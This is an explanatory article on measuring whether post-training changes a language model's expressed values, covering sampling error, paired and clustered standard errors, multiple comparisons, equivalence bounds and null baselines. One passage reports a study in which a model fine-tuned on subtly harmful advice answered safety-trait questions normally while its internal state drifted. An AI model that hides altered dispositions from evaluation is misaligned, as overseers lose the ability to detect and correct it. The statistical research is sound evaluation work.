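# Null baselines and sampling error in claims that post-training changes a language model's values

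## What it means to say that post-training changed a model's values

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text from a very large collection, much of it from the internet. The result is a base model, which can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training is the further training that turns the base model into an assistant or specialises it. Many researchers have reported that post-training also changes the opinions, politics or values that a model expresses. Such a value shift is a measured difference between two checkpoints, the saved states of a model at two points in its training. The two measurements can differ for many reasons besides the training.

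Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect instructions paired with good responses and train the model to give those responses a higher probability. Preference optimization comes next, using pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the preferred response labeled. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes the common methods. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) first trains a separate reward model to predict the preferences and then applies reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. Developers also use reinforcement learning with rewards that don't depend on anyone's preferences,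 such as whether code passes its tests.

Two early studies set the pattern for later claims about models' values. Perez and colleagues (2022) asked language models contentious questions that other language models had written, and found that those trained on human feedback expressed left-leaning, pro-environmental views. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of nine models with those of 60 US demographic groups on a question set called OpinionQA. It reported that models tuned on human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people than the base models did.

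### Four ways of asking

OpinionQA is a multiple-choice opinion survey with 1,498 questions from polls that the Pew Research Center wrote for people. One question is whether technology companies have too much power over today's economy, not enough, or about the right amount. Santurkar and colleagues read off the probability that the model gives each option letter as the next piece of text, rather than having it write a reply. They rescale these probabilities to sum to one and treat the result as the model's distribution of opinion.

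Political questionnaires place the respondent on a scale. Researchers most often use the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". It offers four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, 2024). A weighted sum turns the answers into two coordinates, economic left to right and libertarian to authoritarian, each running from −10 to +10 (*PRISM*, 2024). The test's owners keep the weights secret, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reconstructs them by submitting answers to the scoring page. Changing one answer from one extreme to the other shifts the economic coordinate by 1.11 points on average for an economic proposition, enough to move a model a full point to the left, and the social coordinate by 0.47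 for a social one.

In a forced choice, the model must pick one of two outcomes. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) asks a model which of two states of the world it would prefer, for instance one in which "you receive a pet parrot" or one in which AIs gain the right to own property, and accepts only "A" or "B". From many such pairs, each shown in both orders, the paper fits a utility to every outcome, a number that predicts how often the model will prefer it to the others. The format's obvious weakness is that it cannot register indifference. When *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 models reply "Equal Preference" or "Depends" to comparisons between abstract values, the models did so in 48% to 100% of cases.

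The remaining method is to let the model write freely and have another model label its answers. Bhatia and colleagues ask questions such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", collect five answers to each, and have GPT-4o estimate the probability that each answer supports, opposes or is neutral on the topic. They average each probability over 50 questions and treat these averages as the model's value on that topic. The shift is the later average minus the earlier one. Two of the researchers checked 100 labelled answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

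### What stands behind two numbers

Suppose a study reports that a model's support for policy X rose from 40% to 52% after training. If the study used fifty questions, with one answer each, the number of supportive answers rose from twenty to twenty-six, and another fifty questions might have given a different gap. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions with no randomness, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Each total has a standard deviation of about 5 across the sets of 100 questions that the test's makers might have drawn, so a gap of two is poor evidence that either model is better.

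How much this matters depends on the claim. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes performance on a test's questions from performance on the wider set of similar questions. A study with fifty questions about policy X can show that a model's support rose on those questions without showing that its support for the policy rose in general.

The order of the answers can also affect measured values. Many models have an option bias, a tendency to pick an answer for its letter or position regardless of its content. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) showed pairs of answers in both orders to 35 model configurations. In all 18 configurations with enough usable data, the share of A choices differed significantly from half. If post-training weakens a model's habit of choosing A, and "support" is option B, measured support goes up. Order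 averaging, which means asking in several orders and averaging the results by content, removes much of this effect. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), a study of fine-tuned models, gives the Political Compass Test in agree-first and disagree-first order for that purpose.

Wording can matter as much. Röttger and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when they asked for its "thoughts", and disagreed when they asked for its "view". Some formats are less sensitive to wording. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that rewording had a moderate effect on how models described their own values but very little on their decisions in concrete scenarios. The wording also includes any instruction that forces the model to choose an answer. Without one, three of the four GPT models that Röttger and colleagues tested gave no valid answer to any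 of the 62 propositions, and the fourth gave only one. Base models can also fail to give valid answers because they do not keep to the answer format. In either case, researchers have to decide which responses to count in the denominator of any percentage they report.

A model can also give different answers to the same question, because it draws text at random from its predicted probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, and many researchers set it to zero so that the model always picks the likeliest continuation. This mostly hides the variation. If one checkpoint supports X with probability 0.49 and another with probability 0.51, they are nearly the same, but at temperature zero the first always opposes X and the second always supports it. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises leaving the temperature unchanged and either averaging several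 answers per question or using the probabilities directly.

Open-ended answers are scored by a model, which makes its own mistakes. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models judge the safety of the same chatbot responses. Differences between the judges contributed 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and prompt wording contributed less than 0.5%. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, argues that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison as long as they are the same for both checkpoints. They may differ, however, because post-training also changes the style of a model's answers. For example, a judge that mistakes polite hedging for agreement would find more support in the assistant's answers than in the base model's.

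Finally, training involves random choices, such as the order of the data, so a second run of the same recipe with a different random seed gives a somewhat different model. The 52% describes one model, whereas "post-training raised support for X" is a claim about the recipe. Asking that model more questions won't show what a second run would have produced.

### What a confidence interval covers

The usual statistical test starts with a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no effect. Here, the null hypothesis is that both checkpoints support X equally and the twelve-point difference is due to chance. A null baseline is the result the same measurement would give if the null hypothesis were true. The simplest way to get one is to measure an unchanged model twice, as Kaplan does.

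The standard error is the typical amount by which a result would vary if researchers repeated the measurement on fresh samples. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the result; over many repeated studies, 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true value. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis holds. By convention researchers call a result statistically significant when this falls below 0.05. (It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, though people often read it that way.)

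With 50 questions, and treating the two sets of answers as independent, the twelve-point gap has a standard error of about ten points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −7 to +31 and the p-value is about 0.23, so chance could easily explain the gap. With 500 questions, the standard error falls to about three points, the interval runs from 6 to 18, and the p-value is well below 0.001.

Whether that is decisive depends on what "repeated the measurement" means. The interval that Miller recommends treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger population. It covers the choice of questions and the randomness of the sampled answers, but not answer order, wording, the scoring model or the training run, because the study held those fixed and so provides no information about how much they matter. Messing lists several benchmarks whose published intervals also leave out the choice of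 questions, because they reflect only reruns on the same questions.

The omitted variation can be large. In Messing's safety and ideology examples, the usual standard error was 53% to 70% smaller than one that also counted variation such as that between judges and prompts, so the fuller error was two to three times as big. Adding questions does not help, because it only narrows the interval around the result from one judge and one prompt. Messing also had three language models judge matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. Intervals computed from one judge and one prompt should have contained the average over all the judges and prompts 95% of the time, but did so only 78% of the time once the sample reached 2,000 matches. Applying the same multiples to the 500-question study raises its standard error from three points to between seven and ten, and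 the interval then includes zero. These multiples are probably too large for a before-and-after comparison, because using the same prompts and judge for both checkpoints cancels some of the error, though a study has to measure how much.

### Changed answers and changed values

If the gap remains after all these checks, the model's answers have changed by more than noise. Whether its values have changed is a separate question, but studies often conflate the two.

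Suppose the base model supports X in 40% of its open answers, stays neutral in 40% and opposes X in 20%, and that after post-training the figures are 52%, 20% and 28%. Support rose by twelve percentage points and opposition by eight, so the main change is that the model takes sides more often. Reporting only that support for X grew would be accurate but misleading.

In this literature, a value is something that underlies a model's answers. Bhatia and colleagues define values as latent positions, which they infer from stances, the explicit positions in individual responses. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) likewise holds that a model's values "resist direct observation". Researchers disagree about whether there are any values to infer. Santurkar and colleagues state in a footnote that they do not view language models as having opinions of their own, only as reflecting those of the people involved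 in their design. Mazeika and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that the preferences of large models are coherent. In the largest models they tested, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

Coherence of that sort is evidence that a model's ranking is stable under forced choice, but not that the ranking holds in other formats, where the evidence is mixed. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) borrows from economics the distinction between stated preferences, the principles a model gives in reply to general prompts, and revealed preferences, the pattern of its decisions in concrete scenarios. For one large Llama model, Mahajan and colleagues found a rank correlation between the two of about 0.2. Allowing neutral replies to the general questions was enough to raise it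 to about 0.7. Chetvergov and colleagues gave models the same situations as rating tasks, paired choices and open questions. The resulting value rankings had a median correlation of 0.73 between ratings and choices, but only 0.43 between ratings and open answers. One model, GLM-4.7, gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, chose a different response in every paired comparison, and wrote an open answer about legal options and safety.

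For this reason Röttger and colleagues recommend local claims over global ones. A good experiment can establish a local claim, such as "After this training, the model agreed more often with these propositions in this format." A global claim, such as "Post-training made the model more left-wing," requires the shift to appear across formats that do not share the same weaknesses.

A model's values may also have changed even when its answers have not. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. Until that share passed three-quarters, the model answered questions about self-interest and other safety-related traits just like a model trained on correct advice, although readings of its internal activity moved steadily as the share grew. Kaplan then switched off the step-by-step reasoning that the model performs before it answers,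 leaving its parameters unchanged, and its answers also shifted steadily with the share.

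## How large the sampling error is in a before-and-after comparison

Suppose a study asks two checkpoints the same 50 questions about policy X and collects five answers per question from each checkpoint. The score on a question is the share of its five answers that support the policy. The average score rises from 0.40 before post-training to 0.52 after it. At both checkpoints, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.40 across questions, because the model supports X almost every time on some questions and almost never on others. Whether the 0.12 increase is large depends on the standard error of the difference, which researchers can compute in several ways from the same data.

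### Unpaired and paired standard errors

The average of n independent scores has a variance equal to the variance of a single score divided by n. If the two checkpoints had answered different questions, their averages would be independent and the two variances would add up. The square root of the sum is the unpaired standard error:

SE = √(s₁²/n + s₂²/n)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations before and after post-training. If both are 0.40 and n is 50, the standard error is 0.080. The 95% confidence interval for the shift runs from −4 to +28 points, and the p-value is 0.13.

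But the checkpoints answered the same questions, and their scores tend to be high or low on the same ones. A question about an unpopular detail of the policy will probably get little support from either. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, which subtracts the earlier score from the later one on each question and treats the 50 differences as the data. The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance, so the paired standard error is:

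SE = √((s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)/n)

where r is the correlation between the two sets of scores. If r is 0.7, the variance of the differences is 0.096 instead of 0.32, and the standard error falls from 0.080 to 0.044. The 95% interval is now the estimate plus or minus 8.6 points, which puts the shift between 3 and 21 points with a p-value of 0.006. Nothing about the models or the answers has changed. A reader who has only the two published averages can't do this calculation, which is why Miller asks authors to report the paired differences, their standard error and the correlation.

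Pairing helps more when r is higher. If a base model answers many questions almost at random, its answers will correlate only weakly with those of the assistant made from it. At a correlation of 0.2, the paired standard error in the example would be 0.072, only slightly smaller than the unpaired one.

Wang measured paired standard errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with one answer per question, the standard error of the difference between two models is usually about as large as that of a single model's score. The example fits this rule, since with one answer per question instead of five, the paired standard error would be 0.073 and that of a single checkpoint 0.070. All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so it is still unknown whether the rule holds for opinion questions.

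The standard error also determines what a study could have found. An estimate counts as significant when it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen in 80% of repeated studies, the true shift has to lie another 0.84 standard errors out, since a normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the true value only 20% of the time. The minimum detectable shift is therefore 2.8 standard errors, which is 12.3 points with the paired design and 22.4 with the unpaired one. (Kaplan measures detection limits directly instead of calculating them.)

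If post-training really raised support by five points, only an estimated increase of 8.6 points or more would be significant, so every study that reported a significant increase would overstate it by at least 70%. The number of questions needed to detect a shift grows with the inverse square of its size. Detecting a five-point shift takes 2.8² × 0.096 / 0.05², or about 300 questions.

### Six wordings of each question

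Writing 300 different questions about one policy is hard, so a researcher may instead word each of the 50 questions six ways, which gives 300 before-and-after differences. If the researcher treats these as independent, the standard error is √(0.096/300), or 0.018, and the study seems able to detect a shift of five points.

It can't, because wordings of the same question tend to shift together. Let ρ be the correlation between the shifts on two wordings of one question, and m the number of wordings. The variance of their sum contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each of them ρ times the variance. Compared with independent items, the variance of the average is therefore larger by a factor that statisticians call the design effect:

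design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With six wordings and ρ at 0.5, the design effect is 3.5. The 300 items carry as much information as 86 independent questions, and the true standard error is 0.033. That is lower than the 0.044 from one wording per question, but the minimum detectable shift is 9.4 points rather than five. The researcher who used 0.018 would find a "significant" shift about 30% of the time when nothing had changed. Adding more wordings would help little, because even an unlimited number would not bring the standard error below 0.031.

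Miller's clustered standard error makes this correction without a separate estimate of ρ. Within each cluster (here, the six wordings of a question), the researcher adds up the differences' deviations from the overall average and squares the total. The clustered standard error is the square root of the sum of these squares, divided by the number of items. On real data for Anthropic models, Miller found that clustering made the standard error 3.05 times as large on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which consists of the same maths problems in many languages. Translating a values questionnaire into ten languages and counting each translation as a new question is more like MGSM than DROP. On a third test, RACE-H, the ratio was only 1.10.

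Because ρ varies so much, researchers have to measure it. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated it at about 0.74 for variants of the same school maths problem and 0.03 for programming tasks from the same software project. When Qiu drew 100 maths problems from 100 different templates, the average score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. With ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. The usual confidence interval did not widen, so it contained the true score in 51% of draws, down from 99%. These figures are for a single model's scores. Pairing removes whatever both checkpoints share, so ρ for shifts may be lower, but it may be higher if post-training acts on whole topics at once.

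### Parts of the error that more questions do not reduce

The 0.096 in the example combines what Wang calls data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Because each answer either supports X or doesn't, the averages and standard deviations are enough to separate the two. Prediction noise accounts for about 0.042 and data noise for about 0.054. With twenty answers per question instead of five, prediction noise would shrink to a quarter of its size, and the minimum detectable shift would drop from 12.3 points to 10. Adding more answers would reduce that shift only slightly, because data noise alone keeps it above nine points.

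On most of the tests Wang examined, prediction noise was the larger part, so averaging helped more. For example, on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison with single answers, but only by two to four points after pairing and averaging. Lowering the temperature is no substitute for averaging. In a case Miller works through, where the model's probability of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, setting the temperature to zero removes the prediction noise but triples the data noise, from 1/12 to 1/4.

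Wording, the scoring model and the training run add further variation. Messing uses generalizability theory, a branch of the statistics of testing, to work out how each source of error shrinks as a study uses more questions, wordings, judges or repetitions. In simplified form, and with training runs added, the variance of a measured shift is the sum of five terms:

| Source | Term | Do more questions reduce it? |
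|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Q/n | Yes |
| Sampled answers | A/(nk) | Yes |
| Wording | W/w | No |
| Scoring model | J/j | No |
| Training run | T/t | No |

The capital letters are variances. The study uses n questions with k answers each, w wordings, j scoring models and t training runs. W, J and T come from effects that shift the scores on all questions in the same direction, such as a phrase in the shared instructions that makes the later checkpoint more agreeable. Only effects that differ from question to question average out as n grows.

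Suppose that wording, scoring model and training run each add a standard deviation of two points to the shift (a figure invented for illustration), and that the study uses one of each. With 50 questions, the standard error is then 5.6 points, rather than the 4.4 given by the usual formula. With 500 questions, it is 3.7 rather than 1.4. Even with unlimited questions, it would be 3.5, and the study would need a true shift of nearly ten points to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

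Messing's experiments show how much the relative size of these terms can vary, although none of them included repeated training runs. In the experiment closest to research on values, four leading models wrote answers to prompts on five dimensions of ideology. Three judge models then scored 150 items under five wordings of the instructions and three temperature settings, with eight repetitions, for a total of 54,000 calls per scoring method. When the judges rated conservatism from 1 to 5, differences between items accounted for 72% of the variance. When the judges picked one of two responses, differences between items accounted for 13%, overall differences between judges for 21%, and disagreements between judges about particular items for another 30%. The two set-ups differed in more than the scale, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule, but it suggests that researchers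 can't assume the main sources of error are the same in every format.

In a simulation with variances loosely based on this experiment, the usual 95% interval contained the true value 42% of the time with few items and only 7% with many. Using more than one judge is often the cheapest remedy. For a safety test of 141 prompts, Messing projected that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. The full design, with five wordings, three judges and eight repetitions, would cut it by only 3% more at 120 times the original cost.

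It is uncertain how far these numbers apply to value shifts, because any bias that a judge applies equally to both checkpoints cancels out. J includes only a judge's tendency to treat the two checkpoints differently. Messing notes that the method does not capture this interaction. Researchers can estimate it by having several judges score both checkpoints and comparing the shifts each judge finds.

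T is harder to estimate because doing so takes more than one training run. Wang points out that a new training seed can shift the answers to many questions together, whereas a new random draw of answers affects each question separately.

### When the questionnaire is all that matters

Some researchers would object to counting the choice of questions as error. They would argue that if the claim is that a model's position on the Political Compass Test moved, the test's 62 propositions are the whole population of interest, so a study that uses all of them involves no sampling of questions.

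The objection is correct for that claim. Wang accepts that counting only prediction noise is enough when only a specific set of questions matters, as in a driving test whose questions are published in advance. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* also finds that the usual interval is too wide for a model's score on a fixed set, and that two models can differ significantly on the set without differing significantly on the wider population of similar questions. In the worked example, dropping the data noise reduces the standard error from 4.4 points to 2.9. In an intermediate case, a study draws 500 of the 1,498 OpinionQA questions at random and makes claims only about OpinionQA. Its variance can then be multiplied by the fraction of questions left out, which makes the standard error 18% smaller. Qiu found that predictions of the error were off by 13% to 35%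 when they ignored this kind of correction.

Few authors stop at the narrow claim about the questions tested. A general claim about a model's politics also covers propositions that the test's makers could have written but didn't. If the claim is limited to a fixed set of questions, a study that reads off answer probabilities has no prediction noise, so its standard error is zero and even a shift of a hundredth of a point is certain to be real. Such a result is of little interest because it applies only to those questions, in that wording, for that one trained model.

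Which sources of error an interval includes can change the conclusion. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests models on tasks carried out on a computer's command line. The intervals published on its leaderboard reflect only repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and they don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing recalculated the intervals to include error from the choice of tasks and of the software that connects each model to the computer, and they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

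Still, the broader interval assumes that the questions are a random sample from Miller's larger population of questions. That population is hypothetical, so nobody can check the assumption, and people who write questionnaires don't choose questions at random. If all 50 questions about policy X concern its cost, we can't use a standard error computed from them to infer how the model would answer questions about fairness. So the interval is best read as the minimum uncertainty for a general claim.

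### Small question sets

The formulas so far rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. A typical values study may have too few scores for this approximation. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true scores and counted how often each kind of interval contained them. With 100 yes-or-no questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and with 30, 10 or 3 questions it did so less often. Bootstrap intervals, which come from redrawing the data at random many times, also contained the true score too rarely. The same problem appeared with clustered questions and with paired comparisons of two models.

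The approximation is worst when nearly all answers agree, which post-training can easily cause. Suppose a model opposes X on all 20 questions about it. The estimated variance is zero, so the standard interval runs from 0% to 0% support. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for a single proportion. It contains the true rates that are compatible with the result, which here are 0% to 16%. For paired comparisons they recommend a Bayesian interval. To calculate it, they start with all support rates equally likely, update on the observed answers while allowing for the correlation between the models, and take the middle 95% of the resulting distribution. Both intervals are designed for yes-or-no scores, so neither applies directly to averages of five answers.

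A sign-flip permutation test checks whether the average difference between the two models is larger than chance would explain. If post-training changed nothing, each question's difference was as likely to come out positive as negative. The test flips the signs at random thousands of times and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing models, includes this test and tries every combination of signs when there are twelve questions or fewer. If a question has several wordings, the signs of all its wordings have to flip together.

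A study with 200 questions on five topics has only five independent clusters if its results are meant to generalise to other topics. With five clusters, the textbook correction widens the interval from 1.96 to 2.78 standard errors on either side of the estimate, but the standard error is itself poorly estimated. In Qiu's tests, resampling whole clusters gave intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time with ten maths templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one project. Qiu instead proposes estimating ρ from earlier results and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage on the maths problems to between 93% and 98%. A values study could estimate ρ from another model's shifts on the same questionnaire, provided the questionnaire covers enough topics.

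### Many topics, stances and models

A study that tracks support, opposition and neutrality on ten topics in four models makes 120 comparisons. If post-training changed nothing, about six of them would still have p-values below 0.05, and a paper that described those six would appear to report real changes.

The comparisons are rarely independent, which somewhat reduces the chance of at least one false alarm. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs without correction produced at least one false alarm in 19% of simulations, compared with the 26% expected from six independent tests.

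The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. It reduced the false-alarm rate in this simulation to 4%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and is never less powerful. It applies the strictest threshold to the smallest p-value and a slightly looser one to each p-value after that, and it stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold. For long lists of topics, researchers may prefer the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected proportion of false findings among reported findings instead of the chance of any false finding.

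Even on large tests, some differences are no longer significant after these corrections. Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models on 1,497 exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three did afterwards. Chandrahas reanalysed the published scores of nine models on a test with 14,042 questions. After correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Only the total scores were public, so the analysis was unpaired. A paired analysis might have found some of those three gaps significant.

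With the 120 comparisons in the worked example, the Bonferroni threshold is about 0.0004. The twelve-point shift, with its p-value of 0.006, no longer passes, and the minimum detectable shift rises from 12 points to 19. A researcher who named policy X as the main outcome before looking at the data could test it at 0.05 and treat the other 119 comparisons as exploratory. The correction has to include comparisons that the researcher ran but left out of the paper, and readers usually can't tell how many there were.

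### Showing that nothing changed

Some studies instead report that post-training did not change a model's values. Often the evidence is a p-value above 0.05, which a small study can easily produce even when the values did shift. Suppose the 50-question study had found an increase of one point. The 95% interval would run from −8 to +10 points, which is compatible with both no change and a shift that most people would call large.

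The reader needs an equivalence bound, which is the largest shift still compatible with the data. The usual method uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out an increase as large as some margin and the other to rule out a decrease as large. Both tests succeed at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin on either side of zero. The smallest such margin is the size of the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. For the one-point result that is 8.2 points, so the study supports only the conclusion that post-training moved support by less than 8.2 points in either direction.

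*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) shows one way to choose a margin. It tested whether eight high-scoring models were equivalent on 62 questions, and set the margin at five points because the gap between them and another group of models was 30 to 48 points. It also reported results for margins of three and seven points. Research on values has no obvious gap of this kind to base a margin on, though a replication could use the shift that the original study reported.

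The alternative is to report the bound itself and let readers judge it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this for an experiment with more than 11,000 paired trials, enough data that even an effect too small to matter would differ significantly from zero. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) adds that a bound computed from the data excludes larger effects but does not establish equivalence, because no one specified beforehand which effects would be too small to matter. One of its estimates was −0.09 standard deviations with a bound of 0.17, which is fairly informative. For a replication on a Mistral model, the bound was 0.43, and the paper classes that result as inconclusive.

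Showing equivalence takes slightly more data than detecting a shift. If the true shift is zero, a study like the one in the example needs about 330 questions to have an 80% chance of ruling out shifts of five points or more.

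## Which null baseline answers which question

In a null baseline, "no effect" can mean that the two checkpoints answer alike, that the model answers at random, that its preferences are unrelated to the trait in the claim, or that any other fine-tuning would have changed its answers as much. Each meaning has its own null baseline, and a result can fall far outside the range expected under one but well within the range expected under another.

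| Null baseline | Held fixed | Randomised or varied | False claims it still lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled checkpoint labels | Questions and recorded answers | Which checkpoint gave which answers | "Its values changed", when only its letter habits or its style did; "this recipe does it", when one training run did |
| Shuffled item labels | The model's scores and the human scores | Which model score goes with which human score | "It matches people question by question", when it matches them only on broad groups of questions |
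| Uniformly random answers | Questions and number of options | Every answer | "It has an opinion", when it favours one option whatever the question |
| Unrelated preference ranking | The pairs of items, and perfectly consistent choices | The order of the items in the ranking | "It prefers this trait", when it prefers something correlated with the trait |
| Same model measured twice | Model, questions and procedure | Sampled answers and the judge's scoring | "The content of the training did it", when any training would have |
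| Control fine-tune | Starting model and training procedure | Training data | "The content did it", when the two runs differed by luck or the control data had a slant of its own |

Researchers can compute the shuffles and random baselines from data they already have. Measuring an unchanged model twice, as Kaplan does, requires another round of questions. At temperature zero, the difference between the two measurements is close to zero, so almost any change would exceed it. A control fine-tune requires another training run. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025), for example, fine-tunes models on both a control and a target dataset for each of four tasks.

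Uniformly random answering is usually the weakest of these baselines, because few models answer that way. Suppose a study asks two-option questions in both orders and counts how often the model chooses the same content both times. A random answerer would match half the time, but a model that picks one of the answers 93% of the time, whatever the question, would match 87% of the time (0.93² + 0.07²). *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026), which gives this example, therefore subtracts the agreement that each model's own preference for an option would produce. On its main set of 125 items, some agreement remained for all seven models under all three scoring rules, so the models were responding to the questions.

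### A sign-flip test by hand

Suppose a study asks two checkpoints the same eight questions, ten times each, and support for policy X changes by 30, 20, 40, −10, 10, 20, −20 and 30 points, for a mean change of 15. Swapping the labels "before" and "after" on a question reverses the sign of its change, so a sign-flip test shuffles the checkpoint labels within each question.

Eight questions have 2⁸ = 256 possible sign patterns. The sizes of the changes add up to 180, and making a change negative lowers the total by twice its size. The total is therefore 120 or more only if the negative changes add up to 30 or less:

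| Sum of the negative changes | Total | Number of patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 1 |
| 10 | 160 | 2 |
| 20 | 140 | 4 |
| 30 | 120 | 8 |

That makes 15 patterns. Reversing every sign gives another 15 with a total of −120 or less, so 30 of the 256 patterns are at least as extreme as the observed one. The two-sided p-value is 30/256, or 0.117, which makes the average rise of 15 points on eight questions weak evidence of a shift.

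The normal approximation would have led to a different conclusion. The mean of the eight changes has a standard error of 7.3 points, so it is 2.05 standard errors from zero and the p-value is 0.04. A t-test, which accounts for estimating the standard error from only eight values, gives 0.08. Most of the remaining difference from the permutation test's p-value comes from ties, since 16 of the 30 patterns have a total of exactly 120 or −120 and the permutation test counts all of them.

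The number of questions also limits how small the p-value can be. Eight units have 256 possible sign patterns, and at least two of them, the observed pattern and its mirror image, are as extreme as the data, so the p-value can't be lower than 2/256, or 0.008. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) derives this limit for its own eight-unit test. With five units the limit is 2/32, or 0.06, so a study that flips signs by topic and has only five topics can't reach significance at 0.05, however large the shift. Passing the Bonferroni threshold for 120 comparisons would take at least 13 units.

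Other permutation tests have similar limits. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) tested whether a small model's internal representations of six moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, form the two groups of three that a psychological theory predicts. There are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.10, and no layer of the model could have reached significance. The better evidence against the grouping is that measured similarity was no higher within the groups than between them.

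When a test samples sign patterns at random and none of 10,000 draws is as extreme as the data, the p-value is still above zero because the observed pattern is one of the possibilities. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore adds one to both the count of extreme draws and the total, which gives a minimum p-value of about 0.0001.

### What a study may shuffle

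A permutation test is valid only if the things it shuffles are exchangeable. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) defines this as meaning that rearranging the data does not change their joint probability distribution when the null hypothesis holds. Flipping signs requires the changes on different questions to be independent and the distribution of each change to be symmetric around zero. Symmetry holds if the two checkpoints are interchangeable on every question. It can fail if post-training slightly raises support on most questions and greatly lowers it on a few, leaving the average unchanged. This is usually a minor problem. *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) reports that in simulations with skewed data, sign-flipping generally gave too few false alarms, as long as the observations were independent.

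Ignoring dependence does more damage. In the example with eight questions, the study has 80 answers from each checkpoint. If support rose from 40% to 55%, pooling all 160 answers and shuffling the checkpoint labels on single answers gives a p-value of about 0.08. If the study instead collects 100 answers per question from each checkpoint and finds the same eight changes, the sign-flip p-value is still 0.117, because there are only eight questions. The shuffle of single answers now uses 1,600 answers, and its p-value is less than one in a hundred million.

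The p-value is so small because the shuffle treats answers to the same question as independent, and they are not. If post-training changes how the model reads one question, all its answers to that question after post-training move together. Shuffling single answers breaks up these groups, so the shuffled averages vary much less than real averages would across different sets of questions. The result is still good evidence that the answers to some of these eight questions changed, but not that support for the policy rose in general.

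Shuffling individual answers is correct when the claim concerns one question. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) draws equal numbers of independent responses to a prompt and to an altered version of it, then shuffles the responses between the two groups. It compares responses by similarity, but it doesn't shuffle the similarity scores, because they are correlated.

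A brain imaging study by Winkler, Webster and colleagues shows how the wrong shuffle can change a result. The researchers looked for links between body size and the thickness or area of the cortex in about 500 people, many of them twins or siblings. Four small regions appeared significantly related to height, weight or body mass index when the researchers shuffled people freely, but none of the four was significant when they allowed only shuffles that preserved the family structure. In simulations, the restricted shuffles kept the false alarm rate at the intended 5% and made the test only slightly less likely to find real effects.

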